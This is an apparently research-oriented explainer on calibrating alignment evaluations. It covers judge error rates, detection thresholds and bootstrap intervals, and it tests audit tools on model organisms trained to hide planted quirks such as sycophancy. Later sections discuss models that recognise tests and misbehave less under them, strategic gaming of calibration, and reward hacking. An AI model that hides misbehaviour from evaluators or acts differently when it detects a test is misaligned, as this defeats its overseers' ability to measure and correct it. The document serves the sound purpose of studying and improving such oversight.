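A judge's error rates may change between setting the cut-off and running the test, for instance because a provider updates the model behind the judge. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* gives a sense of how large the change could be. Its gap of 0.083 shrank to 0.002 under joint measurement, and its grader flagged murder about twice as often as it should have. If the false positive rate in the worked example doubled from 2% to 4%, the false alarm rate with a cut-off of six flags would rise from 1.5% to 21%.

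The study retests the unmodified model with each batch as an anchor to check for drift, but this needs a large sample to be useful. The study's misalignment score is the average of two rates, each from 300 responses, and the unmodified model scored between about 0.40 and 0.46 in different batches. If responses are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points from chance alone, so this spread could be due to chance rather than drift. Under the same assumption, an anchor of this size would detect a drift of 8 points about 80% of the time, but a drift of 4 points only about 30% of the time.

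Having the current judge rescore last month's saved transcripts tests the judge alone more precisely. The text is identical, so any change in the scores must come from the judge. The anchor is still needed to detect changes in how the tested model runs.

Technical failures can also change a rate. The grading program in *Shared SFT Lessons* reports no rate if any call to the grader fails, so that a missing grade never counts as a harmless response. If the evaluation in the worked example lost 20 of its 100 grades and kept the same cut-off, its chance of catching a model with 5% sycophancy would fall from 62% to 41%.

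### Where the judge draws the line

Measured rates depend on the judge and on the cut-off score for flagging an output. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Vansh Gupta and others, who rescored the same outputs with different judges and cut-offs and found that the misalignment rate shifted substantially. The ranking of models can be more stable than the rates. Domingues and colleagues got the same ranking of eight models from both of their judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, although the measured effect of fine-tuning on Gemma 3 12B was 0.232 with one and 0.208 with the other.

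Stable rankings are reassuring for a leaderboard, but a detection threshold is a value on an absolute scale, and it changes even when the rankings don't. The next table shows the judge from the worked example at two alternative cut-offs, with invented error rates and with k set each time to keep the false alarm rate at 2% or below.

| Judge's cut-off | Hit rate s | False positive rate f | Flags needed k | 80% detection threshold |
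|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 5% | 11 | 9.3% |
| Original | 90% | 2% | 6 | 6.6% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.5% | 3 | 5.4% |

The strict judge misses almost a third of sycophantic responses but still gives the most sensitive evaluation, because it rarely flags harmless ones. All three would rank a set of models by sycophancy in the same order, apart from differences due to chance.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, and averaging their results doesn't remove a mistake they share. Domingues and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two judges reached 0.80 with each other, but only about 0.6 with a human annotator. The responses that the annotator labelled included a larger share of difficult cases than usual, but when the researchers reweighted the labels to match the ordinary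 mix, agreement with the annotator fell further.

### Cut-offs chosen on the test data

Researchers who choose the cut-off k after seeing the flag counts will usually overstate how well it works. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 zero-dose controls and sets k just above the highest count among them. The observed false alarm rate is then 0 in 20 because of how k was chosen. For a score without ties, the chance that the next clean model exceeds the highest of the first 20 is 1/21, or 4.8%. With five controls, it is 1/6, or 17%. Ties between flag counts reduce these chances somewhat.

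The remedy is to set the cut-off on some models and measure D(x) and α on others. Splitting the responses of a single set of models isn't enough, because the cut-off may be fitted to quirks that other models don't share.

Revising the judge's prompt has the same effect as adjusting a cut-off. Azarm and colleagues found their judge was too strict and revised its instructions. That is reasonable, but developers who keep revising a prompt until the judge agrees with people on a particular set of transcripts need a fresh set to estimate s and f.

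### Many tests at once

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. With 20 independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate each, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% allows each of the 20 tests a rate of 0.25%.

Africa and Mani apply the correction to 28 combinations of seven training methods and four misbehaviours, which lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to about 0.18%. One method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in about three quarters of runs. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from one half 1.9% of the time. That would be significant in a study of one combination but is not after the correction, and Africa and Mani describe the result as consistent in direction only.

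A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. If they tried 20 versions of an evaluation on the same model organisms and published the one with the lowest threshold, that threshold is probably too low. The only reliable way to check it is to run the evaluation on new model organisms.

### When the fit fails

Detection sometimes jumps from none to all between two neighbouring intensities. Suppose an evaluation catches none of ten organisms at 1% and at 2%, and all ten at 4% and at 8%. The steeper a logistic curve is, the better it can fit these data, without limit. A very steep curve fits about equally well with its midpoint almost anywhere between 2% and 4%. Statisticians call this complete separation. The fitting software then either gives a warning or stops at a very large slope with a meaningless standard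 error.

An evaluator can still report an 80% threshold between 2% and 8% without fitting a curve. The evaluation caught none of the ten organisms at 2%, which puts D(2%) below 26%, so the threshold is very probably above 2%. It could still be above 4%, because catching all ten organisms there only puts D(4%) above 74%. If detection never falls as intensity rises, the ten catches at 4% also count as evidence about 8%. Combined with the ten catches at 8%, they put D(8%) above 86%. To narrow the range, researchers should add organisms at about 3% and more at 4%. A penalty on extreme slopes also gives a finite fit, but the slope then depends largely on the penalty.

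When the detection rate falls at high doses, the software reports a plausible but misleading fit and no error. Suppose the detection rates at four rising doses are 15%, 75%, 90% and 40%, with equal numbers of models tested at each dose. The best-fitting S-shaped curve levels off at about 68%, the average of the last three rates. This gives a fitted miss rate of 32%, although the evaluation missed 10% of models at the third dose and 60% at the fourth.

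The right response to a fall in detection depends on its cause. If the strongest dose made the model incoherent, as in Nadaf's steering experiment, researchers can exclude that dose using a coherence limit they set in advance. If the model stayed coherent but became better at hiding, the fall shows a weakness in the evaluation, and excluding the dose would conceal it. Reading a few dozen transcripts is usually enough to tell these cases apart.

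Excluding individual incoherent responses also causes problems. Domingues and colleagues calculate their rates only from coherent responses, and the coherent share of Qwen3 8B's responses fell by 26.5 percentage points on average after fine-tuning. They note that the remaining responses may be a skewed sample. If 40 of a model's 100 responses are coherent and 20 of those are misaligned, its rate is 50% by this method and 20% if all responses count. The exclusion also leaves 40 responses instead of 100, so a fixed number of flags is harder to reach.

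### Error in the measured intensity

Fitting programs usually treat the values on the horizontal axis as exact, but each organism's x is an estimate from a limited number of responses. Random errors in these estimates flatten the curve, and a judge that errs in the same direction for every model shifts it sideways.

For example, suppose half the models recorded at 2% are really at 0% and half are at 4%. The evaluation in the worked example catches 1.5% of the first group and 47.7% of the second, which averages to 25%, while its true detection probability at 2% is 17.5%. If half the models recorded at 10% are really at 5% and half are at 15%, it catches 81% of them, while its true detection probability at 10% is 96.5%. The measured curve is therefore too high at the bottom and too low at the top, which makes the evaluation seem more sensitive to faint misbehaviour than it is and less reliable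 on stronger misbehaviour.

Measuring x on more responses reduces the problem. Researchers who can't do that can fit a model in which each organism has an unknown true intensity and the measured intensity is scattered around it. They should also plot a new measurement of each organism, not the one they used to choose it. If they train 50 organisms and keep those that happened to measure close to 5%, many of these will be further from 5% when measured again.

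### A confidence interval for the threshold

The bootstrap can combine several of these uncertainties into one interval for the threshold. It simulates repeating the experiment by resampling the data, and it must resample whatever would change in a repetition. A new experiment would use new model organisms, so the bootstrap should resample models.

1. At each intensity level, and among the controls, draw models at random with replacement until there are as many as before. A model can appear several times or not at all, and each brings along its measured intensity and all its evaluation runs.
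2. Repeat every step of the analysis that used the data, including the choice of cut-off and the estimation of the judge's error rates, and refit the curve.
3. Record the intensity at which the new curve reaches 80%. If its ceiling is below 80%, record the threshold as infinite.
4. Do this a few thousand times, sort the results, and take the values that cut off 2.5% at either end.

Throwing away the infinite results would make the evaluation look better than it is. If more than 2.5% of the results are infinite, the interval has no upper limit, and the evaluator should report that.

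The width of the interval can depend heavily on whether the evaluator resamples runs or organisms. Suppose an evaluator tests five organisms 20 times each, and the evaluation catches three of them every time and the other two never. The detection rate is 60%. Resampling the 100 runs as if they were independent gives an interval of about 50% to 70%. Resampling the five organisms gives 20% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty in generalizing from five organisms to a sixth.

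The bootstrap fails when the data contain no variation. If an evaluation catches three organisms out of three, every resample also contains only catches, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The right figure is the exact lower bound of 37%. When many organisms come from a few base models, researchers who want to generalise to other base models should resample the base models, though there may be too few of them.

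Published intervals often cover only part of the uncertainty. Domingues and colleagues resampled their evaluation questions 300 times and obtained an interval of 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma 3 12B's average shift. As they note, this leaves out variation between training runs, because they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Africa and Mani's results suggest how large that variation can be. One method trains a model on the answers of its own that a second model ranks highest. It reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in about one run in five.

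### What to report

A reader can check for most of these errors if the report of a sensitivity curve states:

- the behaviour, how the researchers induced it, and how many organisms, base models and separate training runs there are at each level;
- how many organisms the researchers excluded, and the rule they used;
- the measured intensity of every organism and control, with the prompts, judge and number of responses behind it;
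- the number of responses per evaluation, the judge's score cut-off, the number of flags that counts as a report, and whether the researchers fixed these before seeing the results;
- the judge's hit rate and false positive rate, the number of hand-labelled responses behind each, and whether the labels include responses that the judge did not flag;
- the exact versions of the judge and the tested models, the dates of the runs, and the results for any anchor;
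- the false alarm rate, as a count of reports and controls as well as a percentage;
- the threshold with its detection probability and confidence interval, and the unit that the researchers resampled;
- how many behaviours, evaluations and cut-offs they tried, including those they don't otherwise mention.

The fitted curve should come with a table of raw counts that has one row for each model. The table takes up little space and lets readers recalculate the threshold using a different cut-off, curve shape or detection probability.

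## Does a curve measured on induced misbehaviour hold for misbehaviour that arises by itself?

Even a carefully measured curve describes only models that researchers made to misbehave. Suppose the evaluation in the worked example finds no sycophancy in a new model. Because the evaluation catches 80% of model organisms with an intensity of 6.6%, the developer would like to conclude that the new model's intensity is probably below 6.6%. This conclusion assumes that the evaluation catches models that became sycophantic in ordinary training as often as it catches model organisms of the same intensity.

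A developer could test this assumption on older models that became sycophantic unintentionally, by measuring x separately and checking whether the evaluation reports them as often as the curve predicts. At an intensity of 5%, the curve predicts 62%. If the evaluation reported only three of ten models at that intensity, the developer should doubt that the curve transfers, because a result that low would occur only about 4% of the time if the curve held. The available models are a biased sample, though, because they include only those whose sycophancy someone noticed.

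A weaker test compares model organisms that acquired the same behaviour in different ways. If how a behaviour was induced affects how easy it is to detect, we have little reason to expect misbehaviour that arises by itself to follow any one curve.

### The same behaviours, trained in two ways

*AuditBench* allows this comparison. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour in tests. These models show it when told that they are PRISM-4.

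A second round of training taught the models not to confess. Half were trained to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confessions. The other half were trained with KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Each behaviour has four versions, because there were two ways of planting it and two ways of hiding it.

To measure a behaviour's strength, the researchers generated 50 scenarios likely to bring it out, had a classifier score the responses on a ten-point scale, and took the share that scored at least 5. Because the scenarios favoured the behaviour, its rate in ordinary use may be much lower. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama.

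An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent was told that there was something to find, and it investigated no models without a planted behaviour. The success rates therefore have no matching false alarm rate and can't be used as points on a sensitivity curve, but they can be compared with each other.

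Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on the document-trained models and 33.5% on the demonstration-trained ones, both with the milder secrecy training. The gap was much larger with the best tool, in which a helper model writes up to 100 openings and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the same document-trained models and 82.6% on the document-trained models that had gone through KTO. Its success rate averaged 58.0% over all 56 models, which implies only about 31% for the demonstration-trained models. On the demonstration-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse.

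*AuditBench* doesn't match its models on the strength of their behaviour, so differences in strength may explain part of the gap. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because two groups that are almost equally hard to audit by chat should not differ so much when audited with another tool.

The training material is a better explanation. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's bad habits tends to reproduce such documents when asked to continue a text. Misbehaviour that arises by itself in training usually has no such documents describing it. A related tool, which makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, helped the agent detect models that give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, like those in their training examples, and the agent followed up on this hint. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour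 in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, but it rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat.

How detectable a behaviour is therefore depends on how it was induced as well as on its intensity, so each curve applies to one behaviour induced by one method. The researchers recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model whose misbehaviour arises by itself. An evaluator with several curves for the same behaviour could report the lowest.

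Even the lowest curve may be too high or too low for misbehaviour that arises by itself. The researchers warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely. But they also trained their models to keep secrets, and a model that became sycophantic by accident may not have learned to hide it.

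### Damaged model organisms

Training a behaviour into a model can also impair it in other ways. In June 2026, researchers compared a set of public model organisms with the models they came from. Most organisms kept their scores on a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less well, predicted ordinary web text less well and expressed less consistent preferences. The clearest failure was in a version of Qwen3 14B trained to defer to users, which used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, while the original model did so every time.

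One of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, because it is harder to make a model keep a secret when it reasons aloud. They had given Qwen a chat format with no place for reasoning, which probably explains the drop, and their main results come from the Llama models. Another commenter called most of the evidence for damage weak and thought the organisms worked about as well as assistants as they had before. This commenter thought the quirks were too conspicuous for testing audits, which is about as serious a problem for a sensitivity curve as damage would be.

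A detector can react to damage in place of the behaviour. Suppose the judge in the worked example flags 2% of ordinary harmless responses but 10% of harmless responses with broken reasoning, and a planted organism's reasoning is broken 44% of the time. The false positive rate on this organism is then

f = 0.56 × 2% + 0.44 × 10% = 5.5%.

With a cut-off of six flags, the evaluation would report the organism 48% of the time even if it were never sycophantic. If it were sycophantic in 5% of its responses, the evaluation would catch it 93% of the time, compared with 62% for an undamaged model. A developer who calibrated on such organisms would greatly overestimate how well the evaluation will perform on a new model. Testing a zero-dose control with the same damage would expose the error, because its false alarm rate would also be 48%, but testing the untouched Qwen model would not.

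The damage can include the model stating its hidden quirk outright. The same June comparison examined 18,584 texts from the document-trained Qwen organisms, whose instructions did not mention PRISM-4. About 15% of the texts brought up PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden quirk as established fact. That amounts to roughly 3% of all texts. If every organism leaked at this rate, someone reading 100 texts would have about a 95% chance of seeing the quirk described, whether or not the model ever acted on it.

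Some damage comes from plain mistakes. *AuditBench* reports a scan of 11,060 transcripts from its first set of models, in which some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. Of the 2,240 transcripts with the fault, 2,235 came from KTO models, so an evaluation that reacted to invented replies would have picked out the KTO models almost perfectly. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives.

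The retrained models the researchers checked kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests. The models still made up facts, went off on tangents and occasionally produced inappropriate content, which the researchers regard as normal for narrow fine-tuning.

### Models that behave better when they recognise a test

Natural misbehaviour, unlike the planted kind, can also become rarer or disappear when a model is tested. Let r be the rate at which a model misbehaves in the evaluation divided by its rate in ordinary use. In the earlier example of models that flatter half as often under test, r = 0.5. The evaluation detects a model that misbehaves with intensity x in ordinary use with probability D(r·x), so the detection threshold for intensity in ordinary use is the measured threshold divided by r.

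The table applies this to the worked example. The last column shows how often a test of 100 responses would detect a model that, in use, is sycophantic in 10% of its responses.

| r | 80% threshold in use, 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses | Detection at 10% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 1.8% | 0.48% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3.6% | 0.96% | 62.3% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 9% | 2.4% | 17.5% |
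| 0.1 | 66% | 18% | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | none | 36% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| 0 | none | none | none | 1.5% |

At r = 0.1, a model would have to flatter users in two thirds of its responses before the evaluation reliably detected it, and users would presumably have already noticed flattery that frequent. A model that flatters one user in ten is more worrying, because the evaluation would almost always pass it.

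Collecting more responses makes up for a low r, but at r = 0 no number is enough. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour may depend on the test. A model may be fragile and react to superficial regularities in test prompts, or it may strategically choose its behaviour to suit different aims in different settings. If the model is strategic, a finite set of tests can't establish what it would do elsewhere. It doesn't need to identify tests with certainty, because it can use any consistent difference between test prompts and real ones to decide how to behave.

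The correction depends on how researchers measured x for the organisms. If they measured it on ordinary requests and the organisms behaved better in the evaluation, the curve already includes that effect. Correcting the threshold then means multiplying it by the organisms' r and dividing it by the new model's r. If both are 0.5, the threshold stays the same.

### How far do recognised tests change behaviour?

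If a model recognises a share a of the test prompts, and misbehaves on those at a fraction b of its usual rate, then

r = 1 − a·(1 − b).

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves once it has recognised the test, so r = 1 − a. If a is 80%, about the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in Ivanov's transcripts, r is 0.2 and the threshold is 33%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives about 29% for a measure based on the model's internals. Using that figure for a gives r = 0.71 and a threshold of about 9%.

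Counting how often a model mentions tests is a poor way to estimate *a*. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open models. At each model's best layer, the classifier separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an ROC area above 0.7. But on prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test.

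Such classifiers may rely partly on the format of benchmark prompts. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated prompt format from context, Llama 3.1 8B's score for telling tests from real use fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. The best open model reached 0.622.

The value of b is harder to measure. Researchers usually suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic found that doing this to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*), mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. It had limited effects on other evaluations. The result for Mythos Preview was similar, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression,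 Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. For Claude Opus 4.7, however, Anthropic reported a larger rise in deception than for earlier models.

These experiments don't measure r directly. Anthropic points out that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 detects misuse. If so, the deployed model would make the same check in real use, and the suppressed model would look worse than the deployed one.

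Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found direct evidence of a related problem in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified 5,000 neurons whose activity differs between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning, then held each neuron at the level it usually has outside those sentences. Across QwQ and three other models, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 12.6%–51.8% to at most 1.4%. QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests, but the loss of these mentions explained only 4% to 10% of that drop. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which the researchers could restore while keeping mentions of tests rare.

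Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can make r too low if it also weakens refusal. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in a test, and with 20% once researchers suppress its awareness. If the whole increase comes from the loss of awareness, r is 0.5. If half of it comes from weakened refusal, the rate without awareness is 15% and r is 0.67. If only a tenth comes from the loss of awareness, the rate is 11% and r is 0.91. Suppression can also make r too high, since some methods stop a model from mentioning tests without removing its recognition of them. Feng and colleagues' method did lower an internal measure of that recognition.

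Recognising a test can even make a model behave worse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it thought someone was testing its limits. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that when a harmful request came with a hypothetical framing, models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as they switched the other way. The framing changed almost nothing on harmless requests. In such cases r may be above 1, and the evaluation would overstate the danger.

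The measured effects on most kinds of misbehaviour are modest, which argues against assuming r = 0.1 by default. But none of these suppression experiments measured how often the same model misbehaves in real use, and verbal awareness is still rising in some models. Anthropic reports significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessors. A developer can estimate r better by making the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running tasks from records of real use in an evaluation environment, which shows whether the task or the environment reveals that it is a test. If misbehaviour rises as the clues are removed, the earlier rate was too low, and the size of the rise gives an upper bound on the earlier test's r, as long as the changes didn't also make misbehaving easier.

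### Who checks the calibration?

*Calibrating alignment evals* acknowledges that a capable model can reason about the test and may game the proposed calibration too. Mutation testing doesn't have this problem because a program can't tell that it is being tested. Calibration also gets harder as models become more capable. And if every evaluation needs a calibration, each calibration seems to need its own check, which leads to an infinite regress.

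The post's reply to the first part is that calibration targets the evaluation and not the model, so researchers can do it without the model's knowledge. They have somewhat more room to do this than in an ordinary evaluation, because they choose the organisms, know what they planted, and can discard an organism that behaves strangely. But an organism made from a capable model inherits much of its ability to recognise tests, so the problem of concealing the test remains. An organism that hides its planted behaviour will make the evaluation look worse than it is, which is at least a cautious error, but one that plays up the behaviour because it has guessed what the researchers want will make the evaluation look better than it is. Even if calibration stays secret, the next model may recognise the evaluation and have a different r.

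The post suggests a harder trial, in which researchers train a model to pass the evaluation while misbehaving in held-back scenarios. If they succeed, they have an organism with r near zero, and the evaluation has no useful threshold for models of that kind. If they fail, the post concludes that the evaluation has discriminative power. This conclusion is too strong, because the researchers may simply have trained the model badly. Catching a few such models would also be weak evidence, and a model under stronger pressure to pass might find a way that the researchers didn't.

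According to the post, the series of checks need not be endless, because it can stop at cases simple enough for people to judge reliably. In the worked example, someone with an answer key can tell whether a response endorses a user's wrong date for a battle. Such labels give the judge's hit rate and false positive rate, which are used to predict a curve that is then tested on the organisms. The answer key also avoids human raters' bias towards agreeable answers, which would otherwise affect this final check.

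The answer is sound for simple cases, but evaluators then have to extrapolate to harder ones. As with the judge in Azarm and colleagues' study, success on blatant cases is weak evidence of success on subtle ones. For a behaviour such as quiet sabotage of a long research project, even an expert may be unable to tell whether a mistake was deliberate. Model organisms help because researchers know what they trained the model to do, although they still have to check that the training worked. In a coding task, they could have the model sabotage the work in a way any reader can verify, such as by deleting a particular line from a file, and measure how often the evaluation detects it.
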